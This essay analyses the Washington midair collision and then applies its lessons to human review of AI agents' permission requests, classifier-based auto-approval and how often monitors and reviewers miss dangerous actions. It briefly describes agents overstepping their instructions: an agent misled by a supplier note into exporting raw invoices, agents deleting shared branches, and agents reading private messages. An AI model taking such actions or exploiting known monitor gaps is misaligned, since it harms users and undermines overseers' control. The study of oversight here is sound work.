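In the last two minutes before the collision, the controller and the pilots made 29 transmissions, or about one every four seconds. The controller spent 72 of those 120 seconds speaking or listening. Calls also overlapped, because the tower kept helicopters and airplanes on separate frequencies even when one controller worked both, so a pilot on one frequency couldn't hear that somebody on the other was already talking. One American Airlines crew called three times in a little over 90 seconds.

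The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. He said afterwards that he had meant to do so later, but had other priorities and expected the jet to land before the helicopter reached its path. He deferred the call, in the sense used earlier for en-route controllers, but had no reminder and no set time for it. His estimate was only slightly wrong. When the aircraft collided, the jet was about 2,500 feet from the runway, or about 12 seconds' flying at 120 knots.

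When the alert started, the controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter 16 miles away. About six seconds later, he asked the Black Hawk crew whether they had the jet in sight. FAA rules called for a safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, telling the crew which way to turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that such an alert to either crew could have allowed them to avoid the collision. It thinks he asked a question because this took less mental effort than working out a direction and a manoeuvre under time pressure. The question also didn't tell the instructor pilot to look for the jet ahead and to the left, as the words "ten o'clock" would have done.

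The controller had told the crew to pass behind the jet, and a full readback would have repeated that instruction. Its absence from their reply was the last clue that they hadn't heard it. But the reply answered his earlier question and otherwise sounded right, and he had about 15 seconds left to notice the omission.

The jet's crew had little chance to save themselves. Their collision-avoidance system issues no instructions to climb or descend when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, and their airline had trained them not to manoeuvre on a traffic announcement alone. They could hear the controller's radio calls but not the helicopter's. If they were listening, they heard him tell somebody to pass behind a jet of their type and then approve visual separation, which would have suggested that the other crew was dealing with the problem.

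### An arrangement that had always worked

The NTSB attributes the controller's confidence to expectation-driven processing, in which people take in information quickly and with little effort when events go as they expect. A controller who has heard thousands of pilots promise to stay clear, and has then seen them do it, doesn't need to watch each one closely. This leaves more attention for other aircraft but makes a deviation harder to notice, especially under a heavy workload.

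Hollnagel would recognise this as "It normally works". Unlike the Los Angeles and LaGuardia controllers, this one had delegated a task and had reason to think somebody was doing it. Asked a minute before the collision whether the helicopter would stay clear, he could have answered that its pilot had the jet in sight.

The NTSB calls this explanation only likely, and other things could also have delayed him. Most of the aircraft he was talking to were south and west of the airport, while the collision was to the southeast. Two sets of lights converging slowly at night are hard to notice, even for someone who expects trouble. In a study the NTSB cites, expert tower controllers took an average of 14 to 204 seconds to detect abnormal events, depending on the event. The collision happened 109 seconds after the approval, so a controller without misplaced trust might also have been too slow.

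Between January 2018 and February 2025, FAA radar data included 348 encounters in which a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 came within 500 feet of an airplane using the airport, an average of 5.6 a month. The controller had qualified to work the runways and helicopters in May 2024. At that rate, the whole tower would have had about 45 such encounters between then and the accident, spread over every shift and every controller. None had ended in a collision, so nobody could have learned the risk from personal experience.

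Citing Vaughan and Rasmussen, the NTSB also says that reliance on visual separation led to a drift in the practices of controllers and helicopter crews. Its evidence mostly describes how people worked in the last few years. It has no figures on how often pilots claimed to see traffic too early in, say, 2010, so the habit may have been old and stable. The evidence of drift is much better for the tower's staffing rules.

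### What the helicopter crew expected

The instructor pilot probably looked at the wrong aircraft. When the controller first mentioned the jet, it was one of five approaching from the south, all of them points of light near the horizon. The crew was wearing night vision goggles, through which a bright light can seem closer than a dim one. The instructor pilot answered almost immediately and never pointed the jet out to his colleague, although the crew had discussed other obstacles and traffic throughout the flight. The NTSB takes this as a sign that he answered out of habit.

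He expected from past experience that the jet would be on his right. In the previous year, only 5–7% of the jets landing towards the north had used runway 33. Since he hadn't heard the word "circling", he would have had to work out from the runway number alone that this jet would cross in front of him. His last instruction, to come left, makes sense if he thought the controller was worried about traffic for runway 1, because turning left would have taken the helicopter away from those jets.

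Past flights gave helicopter pilots another reason to expect no conflict. One Army pilot had flown Route 4 about 200 times and met traffic for runway 33 on fewer than ten flights. Each time he approached that traffic's path, the tower had told him to hold. Other pilots also described being held, and many assumed that the height limit and the controllers would always keep them clear of the jets. But no procedure required controllers to hold helicopters, so each controller could decide whether to do it. If the instructor pilot had a similar history, not being told to hold may have reassured him.

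This resembles the invented example of two checkers who trust each other. The pilots could be casual about identifying a jet because the controllers usually held them when it mattered, and the controllers could do without a hold because the pilots said they could see the jet. Suppose, for illustration, that of 1,000 northbound jets that controllers point out to helicopter crews, about 60 are going to runway 33. Controllers hold the helicopter in 54 of these cases, and crews find the right jet in half of the other six. That leaves three cases out of 1,000 in which nobody is keeping the aircraft apart, and in most of those they will miss each other anyway. If controllers stopped holding helicopters, the three would become 30. Even then, a crew that always answered "in sight" would be right or do no harm at least 97% of the time.

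### Five hours with one controller

Reagan National's tower had a separate position for helicopter control. A supervisor had combined it with the runway position at 15:40, more than five hours before the collision. Two controllers had worked the positions separately for only about an hour and 20 minutes that day. Under the tower's procedures, the positions should normally be separate until 21:30 on weekdays.

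Three qualified controllers were on a break, and the supervisor on duty said he had enough people to split the combined positions, so staffing doesn't explain why they stayed combined. He didn't think a split was needed. He remembered the tower handling "one helicopter at a time" in the hour before the collision, but the recordings show three to five for most of the last 20 minutes.

The Washington controllers gave the same arguments for and against combining positions as those in Frankfurt. The controller on duty had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thought about asking for the positions to be split, but then a helicopter left. He said he would have asked if two more had arrived. Washington had no rule like Frankfurt's "enough" rule, and its procedures gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief.

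Soper traces how the tower's rule on the helicopter position became weaker:

| Year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The position "must be open" |
| January 2023 | It "must normally be decombined", and supervisors must log the reason for combining it |
| June 2023 | Supervisors no longer have to log when they combine it |
| 2024 | It "should normally be decombined", and supervisors no longer have to log the reason |

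According to the NTSB, auditors had already found in February 2020 that supervisors were combining the positions without logging it. Frankfurt had also once had a rule that people ignored, and its managers responded with a formal trial. Washington's managers instead loosened the rule, so supervisors no longer had to write down a reason. The published evidence doesn't show why the managers did this. The NTSB could still tell from other records how long the positions had been combined on the day of the collision, but not why the supervisor had combined them.

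With the positions split between two controllers, one would have had seven airplanes and the other five helicopters. The NTSB says only that the Black Hawk crew "might" then have received a better and earlier warning, which seems right. A helicopter controller would probably have approved visual separation too, because everyone did, but would have had more time to watch what the crew did next.

An assistant controller was also responsible for spotting conflicts, but in the final minutes she was writing down what the helicopters were doing, which the NTSB says could have waited. The supervisor could have stepped in as well. He had been in the tower for more than four hours without leaving and had supervised for the last two hours and 25 minutes. The two-hour limit on controllers' time at a position doesn't cover supervisors. The NTSB concludes that he was probably less alert by then and also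 blames "his complacency". The long stint is on record, but "complacency" is mostly another way of saying that he didn't notice the traffic building up.

Another midair collision, over Überlingen in southern Germany, killed 71 people in July 2002. A controller in Zurich was working alone that night, covering two workstations while his colleague rested. Managers had tolerated this practice for years. Maintenance work had also degraded his conflict alert and telephone lines. At Washington the equipment was working and other people were in the room, so an extra person in the tower helps only if they are assigned part of the traffic or are watching it.

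### An alarm that sounded all evening

The conflict alert worked as designed, sounding 26 seconds before the collision. But controllers at Reagan National heard it often, sometimes for aircraft that were already moving away from each other. It can be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. Radar recordings for the last 18 minutes contain five separate alerts, or about 17 an hour.

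The NTSB cites a 2007 study of 607 alerts at 22 American facilities, which estimated that 81–87% were a nuisance. If the same was true at Washington, a controller working for two hours at that rate would hear about 33 alerts, of which only four to six would be useful. Even then, the controller would often have dealt with the problem already. In the study, controllers who acted on a conflict did so before the alert in two-thirds of cases. People would be unlikely to keep treating such a sound as an emergency.

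Wilson calls desensitization "a concern", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The controller responded within about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing another call. Desensitization might better explain what he said than how quickly he responded. All conflict alerts look and sound the same, whether the computer predicts that two aircraft will pass a mile apart or collide, and a mild question is a natural response to an alarm that is usually harmless. The supervisor didn't remember hearing the alert.

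Visual separation has no minimum distance, which may also have mattered. Under radar separation, 1.6 miles would have been almost at the limit, and the controller would have had to separate the aircraft whatever the pilots could see. Instead, he had to decide for himself whether 1.6 miles was too close for aircraft closing at about 200 knots.

### The route and the warnings

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, for failing to review the route and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It then cites the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, followed by the helicopter crew, the tower team and the Army's handling of altimeter errors.

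The problem with the route was visible before the accident. The vertical margin of 75 feet was smaller than the 100 feet by which both the Army and the FAA allow pilots to stray from their intended height. The Black Hawk's altimeters also probably read about 100 feet too low, so its crew thought they were below the 200-foot limit when they were well above it. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. In just over a year of flight data, 49% of the 523 helicopter flights analysed on that part of Route 4 exceeded the height limit at some point.

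The FAA's rules required a review of the route chart every year, but it couldn't produce a record of any. It also received several warnings:

- In 2013, after a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area, a group of the tower's controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. Members say they repeated the idea later and got no formal answer. This account rests on their testimony, because the NTSB couldn't obtain documents.
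- The group later asked the FAA to mark three danger areas on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft would collide. The FAA refused because "hot spots" were for traffic on the ground.
- In 2023, approach controllers asked for fewer arrivals per hour. A manager at the tower was told that the request was "too political".
- Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024.

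Some of the data look more alarming now than they would have before the collision. One FAA system recorded airplanes and helicopters coming within a mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 390 times a month. Many of those encounters must have been legal, with a pilot watching the other aircraft. The FAA's reviewers mostly checked whether anybody had broken a rule, and visual separation has no minimum distance. They classified none of the 874 automatic reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025 as a near midair collision.

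Auditors had also noticed the habits. In June 2022, a team found 33 violations by the afternoon of its first day and suspended the audit to help the tower fix them. In 2023, another team saw helicopters pass close to airliners without controllers telling either crew. Both teams saw and reported the problems, unlike the evaluators who visited Los Angeles before the 1991 accident. The NTSB faults the FAA for treating their findings as a list of lapses rather than as signs of a tower under too much pressure. The tower's operations manager described the attitude there as "just make it work".

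This supports part of Hollnagel's argument. The controllers' adjustments kept a badly designed system going, and their success let managers put off redesigning it. But the remedy is closer to Leveson's. In a statement attached to the report, Homendy writes that human error "isn't a cause; it's a consequence", and names Leveson among the scholars the board draws on. If the FAA had moved the route in 2013, the instructor pilot could have misidentified the jet without hitting it.

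The FAA was also weighing things other than efficiency. One member of the controllers' group remembered hearing that the route had to stay for security or continuity of government. The efficiency–thoroughness trade-off doesn't describe a decision made for those reasons very well.

### What the NTSB recommended and what the FAA changed

In January 2026, the NTSB made 33 new recommendations to the FAA. For visual separation, it wants all controllers to receive recurrent training, using realistic scenarios, on the limits of what pilots can see and on when workload, weather or staffing make the method unsuitable. This remedy is surprisingly mild, because the NTSB doesn't propose a minimum distance or a ban on approving visual separation when the other aircraft is still only a point of light. In the same report, the NTSB says that telling pilots to look harder can't overcome those limits, and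 it is hard to see why telling controllers about them would do much better at a tower with a jet every 100 seconds.

Its proposals for equipment and airspace are stronger. It recommends new helicopter routes that provide vertical separation from approach and departure paths, cockpit displays that show pilots where nearby traffic is, and conflict alerts that reflect how serious a conflict is. An FAA manager testified that the software could use different colours or sounds. At Washington, such an alert might have gained only a second or two, but it could have made it clear to the controller that he needed to give an order.

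The NTSB recommends limiting how long supervisors work without a break, giving them a tool for assessing risk during a shift, and requiring them nationwide to log every decision to combine another position with the runway controller's, along with the reason. It also recommends annual training in threat and error management for all controllers. The log is probably the cheapest of these measures and among the most useful, because supervisors have to stop and think of a reason, and managers can judge afterwards whether it was a good one.

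The FAA had already made the most important change by restricting helicopters near the airport immediately after the collision and, on 14 March 2025, removing the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. It also stopped using runway 33 during certain helicopter flights. In February 2025, it cut the arrival rate for runway 1 in good weather from 36 to 30 an hour, below the 32 that the approach controllers had requested in 2023. In October 2025, the approach controllers began limited use of a system that spaces arrivals by time, which had been installed but inactive for at least ten years. The FAA expected to have it fully working by March 2026.

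By January 2026, the FAA had also audited its helicopter charts nationwide. It gave itself until 29 October 2026 to correct them and planned to publish stricter rules for designing helicopter routes in December 2026. Breaks for supervisors may take longer to arrange, because somebody has to relieve them. When the aircraft collided, Reagan National's tower had four supervisors available for duty. In January 2026, it had three, although the FAA had authorised eight.

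## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Washington's controllers approved visual separation based on a pilot's short reply. People who supervise AI agents also approve requests on little evidence, sometimes hundreds of times a day. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse them.

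### What a permission prompt leaves out

A typical approval prompt shows the agent's next step and two buttons. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever is in setup.py. A reviewer who hasn't opened that file doesn't know what they are allowing.

Sometimes a reviewer can't judge a step even with its full details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Misled by text in a supplier's note, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable. The reviewer can spot the problem only by remembering the original restriction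 and tracing where the file's contents came from.

| Request | What the reviewer usually sees | What a full check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command | The command | What it will change or delete, including through any script it starts, and whether anyone could restore it |
| Change code | The changed lines, often with a test result | The requirements, the surrounding code and the cases the tests leave out |
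| Send a message | The recipient, the text and the name of any attachment | Where the contents came from, and what the user said must not leave |

The controller who mistook an A330 for a medium aircraft could have corrected the mistake by reading one letter on a radar label, but few of the checks in this table are that quick.

### A day with 400 requests

Suppose a reviewer gets 400 requests in a day and a full check takes three minutes. These are invented numbers, but they show the size of the problem:

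400 requests × 3 minutes = 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours

8 hours ÷ 3 minutes = 160 requests

A reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours can fully check 40% of the requests, and can look briefly at the rest only by doing fewer full checks. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with a plain prompt took a median of 16 seconds to decide. If each brief look took that long, the reviewer could do 136 full checks and 264 brief looks in the day.

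Three minutes is also optimistic for code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), people did short programming tasks with a coding agent. Those who found and fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, including writing and repairing the code with the agent. At that rate, a reviewer would finish 44 tasks a day.

Reviewers use agents to save time, and full checks could use up all the time saved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that having to approve each request cancels out the time an agent saves, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

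### Hollnagel's rules of thumb in code review

"It looks fine" is the easiest of Hollnagel's rules to recognise here, because language models produce work that looks finished whether or not it is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six Python tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

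Those 71 tasks also illustrate "It has been checked earlier by someone else", with the tests serving as the earlier check. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality, so anyone who treated a pass as proof that the code was correct went against their instructions. When a test failed visibly, participants readily saw that the code was wrong.

A reviewer who thinks "It will be checked later by someone else" often expects a colleague to read the change before it becomes part of the product, or expects problems to appear in staging, a private copy of the system where teams try out changes. Testing there may reveal a crash, but it can't undo a message that the agent has already sent.

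Often there is no record that a later colleague checked an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a shared codebase, that agents had written for popular open-source projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and people visibly took part in reviewing only 16%.

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those written by humans, so they do not seem to neglect agents' work in particular. The kind of review differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans' had comments only from humans. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were commands to an agent, such as to fix a failing test. Some developers will have read the code without commenting, so these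 figures understate human review of both agents' and humans' work. Even so, a reviewer who counts on a later human check is taking a considerable risk.

### How often people approve

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published the most data on approvals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval.

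Many users have also turned off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic data in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The difference may also arise because people who dislike supervising an agent this way stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

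Of the 107 developers who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews with 17 other developers, in which people described their oversight as spot-checking.

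### What would show careless approval

A 97% approval rate could mean that reviewers are careless or that 97% of the requests deserve approval. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the rest. Somebody who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops only about one harmful request.

To tell the reviewers apart, we need to know which requests were harmful and how many of those each reviewer stopped. Records of whether a reviewer opened the file help a little, as do decision times, since nobody can read a 200-line script in two seconds. The most direct method is to plant harmful requests and count how many each reviewer rejects.

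In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is strong evidence that people approve prompts without reading them, but the testers had less reason to read than most users do. They weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. The decline over a session is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The figures therefore compare different people, and those who clicked through fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to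 replace most prompts with an automatic check.

Other experiments found better performance, though still a poor one for a safeguard:

| Study | Reviewers | Faulty items | Share approved or left unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 86% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people with basic Python or better | Two hidden defects in six tasks | 61% |
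| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 20 volunteers | Six violations in 12 requests | 55% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | Seven excessive actions in 18 | 40% |

The last row comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel, and seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Not all approvals of those seven actions were careless. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action lowers the approval rate to 32%. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant read private messages that the task didn't require.

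Reviewers missed the most in the study where faulty items were rarest. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity caused the misses, but this would fit the expectation-driven processing that the NTSB blamed at Washington. The share of real requests that are bad is probably much closer to the share in Anthropic's test than to half.

### Do reviewers distrust AI-written code?

Many developers say they check an agent's work more strictly than a colleague's. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. More than half said they would accept an AI-written change once they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves. Fewer respondents considered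 test coverage sufficient for AI-written code than for human-written code.

Behavioural evidence gives this some support. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code. More rounds could mean stricter reviewers or worse code.

In a controlled experiment for *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject small revisions labelled as the work of a human or an AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Hollnagel would expect people to check less when checking takes more effort. But mistakes in complex code are also harder to find for someone who checks just as carefully, so we can't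 tell from acceptance rates alone whether the developers checked less.

The survey and the experiment may both be right, since developers can demand more evidence for a large change that an agent has written and still judge a three-line revision by how it looks. But the survey, like the air traffic interviews, records only what people say they do.

### How far the comparison with controllers goes

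Reviewers and controllers both have more to check than they have time for, and both see that most of what they don't check turns out fine. Their working conditions are otherwise quite different.

Controllers need a licence or certificate and must qualify for the positions they work, while anyone with an account can approve an agent's commands. Skill seems to matter. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Employers who wanted to qualify reviewers would do better to test their knowledge of the work than their familiarity with the tool.

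Managers can also cap a controller's traffic, as the FAA did when it cut Washington's arrival rate after the collision. The number of actions a reviewer has to approve depends largely on how many agents they start. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer, Kai, who usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when needed.

A controller can measure whether two aircraft are the minimum 5 miles apart, but a reviewer has no similar measure of whether a code change is good enough. The closest equivalent is a flat prohibition. More than half of the respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey, for example, said they would never give an agent administrator access. Within such limits, the reviewer, much like the Washington controller under visual separation, has no fixed point at which to step in.

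Neither controllers nor people who review code get much feedback on the checks they skip. The Finnish and Hong Kong observers found that most controllers' errors passed without anyone appearing to notice. But when a controller turns an aircraft the wrong way, the mistake is often visible on the radar within minutes, whereas a hidden defect in code may do nothing until a particular customer asks for a refund months later. By then the reviewer may have approved hundreds of similar changes.

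Agents can also repeat an error on a scale that controllers can't. A controller who confuses two runways endangers the aircraft on those approaches. An agent told to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work) might wrongly include those its user's colleagues share, and could delete them in 50 projects before anyone objects. Anthropic describes a similar case, in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server.

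Reviewers have it much easier than controllers in one respect, because an agent waiting for permission does nothing, while aircraft keep moving as a controller thinks. A reviewer with 400 requests and time for 160 could leave the other 240 until the next day. The work would be late, which is often a serious problem, but the delay wouldn't make any request more dangerous. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for a reviewer than for a controller with two aircraft closing on each other.

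### Is it sensible to approve by pattern?

Reviewers who approve by pattern decide by the type of request. For actions they can easily undo, this is often the right decision. Suppose one edit in 200 is wrong and undoing it takes ten minutes. Fully checking all 200 would take ten hours to save those ten minutes. Many users seem to distinguish between actions they can easily undo and those they can't. They reject far more plans than individual commands, and 77% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

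The opposing view is that people who approve actions by pattern remain in the process but don't oversee the content. A reviewer who allows "python3 setup.py" because it resembles yesterday's command has checked only the file name, not what the script does. The invoice example is worse because the user did ask for a report to be sent to the auditor, so the pattern is correct. Anyone who later reads the log will see that a person approved the action and may assume that somebody checked it.

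There is evidence of harm from both habits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Like controllers' incident reports, these reports leave out the times when the same habits did no harm.

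Approving an action because it fits a familiar pattern is defensible when the pattern determines the worst possible outcome. For example, if a project folder has a complete version history, somebody can undo any edit inside it. But knowing only that an agent wants to run a script or send a file doesn't tell the approver how bad the result could be. When the pattern is enough to decide, software can apply it more reliably than a tired person, so there is little reason to show a prompt.

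### Fewer prompts for riskier actions

Anthropic has largely adopted this reasoning. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans have used "auto mode" by default. In this mode, agents can freely read files and edit within the project, while a second model, the classifier, checks most other actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands in the experiment.

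The classifier did less well on real cases. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

If four of the 400 hypothetical requests were dangerous, a classifier with those error rates would stop about three of them, along with one or two harmless ones. A person could fully check these roughly five requests in 15 minutes. But at least one dangerous action would get through on about half the days, and nobody would be asked to approve it. In practice, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code first lets the agent look for a safer way. It switches to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

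Adding a person behind the classifier wouldn't help much if that person reviewed commands the way Anthropic's testers did. The classifier missed 116 of the planted commands, and the testers rejected six of those. If the two had missed commands independently, as the two-checker calculation assumes, the testers would have rejected about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been unusually hard for people to catch too.

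People don't necessarily become more careful when they see fewer prompts, either. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the participant, including all seven excessive ones. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight for those who saw every prompt. They still approved 46% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the other group. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement.

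Standing rules did worse. Yan had a third group write their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Writing the rules may have made them feel that the boundary was already in place, although Yan didn't test this.

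### Prompts that show the consequence

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that the content of a prompt matters more than the number of prompts. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Display | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
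| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, assembled into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the original instructions and the history. The assembled statement may have added something, but the adjusted difference from the full log, about eight percentage points, is uncertain enough that there may be no effect. Reviewers took at least twice as long with either display as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, 400 decisions would take 3.7 hours, and reviewers would still approve about a quarter of the violations.

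A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record of an agent's steps and tested it on 12 people. Participants using the new display found errors faster but not meaningfully more accurately, and when they missed an error they were more confident than people using the old display. In an earlier session, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order, although the browser showed two. A summary is useful to a reviewer only if it comes from a record of what happened, not from the agent's own account.

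### Sampling, planted errors and limits on volume

A reviewer can fully check a random sample of changes instead of glancing at all of them. This works well for errors that agents repeat. If the same mistake affects 50 of 400 changes, a sample of 20 has about a 94% chance of including at least one of them, and the 20 checks take an hour. For a mistake that occurs only once, the chance is 5%. Sampling therefore suits reversible work, where the team can find a pattern afterwards and correct every instance, but it doesn't protect against a single irreversible mistake, such as deleting a database.

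A team could plant errors among the requests its reviewers check to measure what share they catch, which approval rates don't show. Planting four among each day's 400 requests would give 80 results after 20 working days, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 11 percentage points. The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes but have no effect if approved. Reviewers also need to know that the tests exist and that managers won't use them for discipline, or they will treat them as a trap. Someone might also notice a real attack and assume it is a test.

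It is less clear whether such tests make people more careful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. If alertness fades that fast, occasional tests will do little to maintain it. Telling people their results may work better. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice could account for some of the improvement.

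A limit on volume is the simplest remedy and the closest to air traffic control practice. A team could stop its agents when the queue exceeds what its reviewers can check that day, and let any reviewer pause them without giving a reason, as Frankfurt's "enough" rule did for combined positions. The limit would give reviewers time for full checks, but wouldn't ensure that they did them. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue from too many prompts can explain only a small part of why they approved them.

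Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers depend on). Kai similarly goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. This reserves human attention for decisions where a mistake would be serious, but it also means relying on people for the actions that are hardest to undo. Before a company does that, it should plant some errors among the requests to approve such actions and find out how many its reviewers catch.
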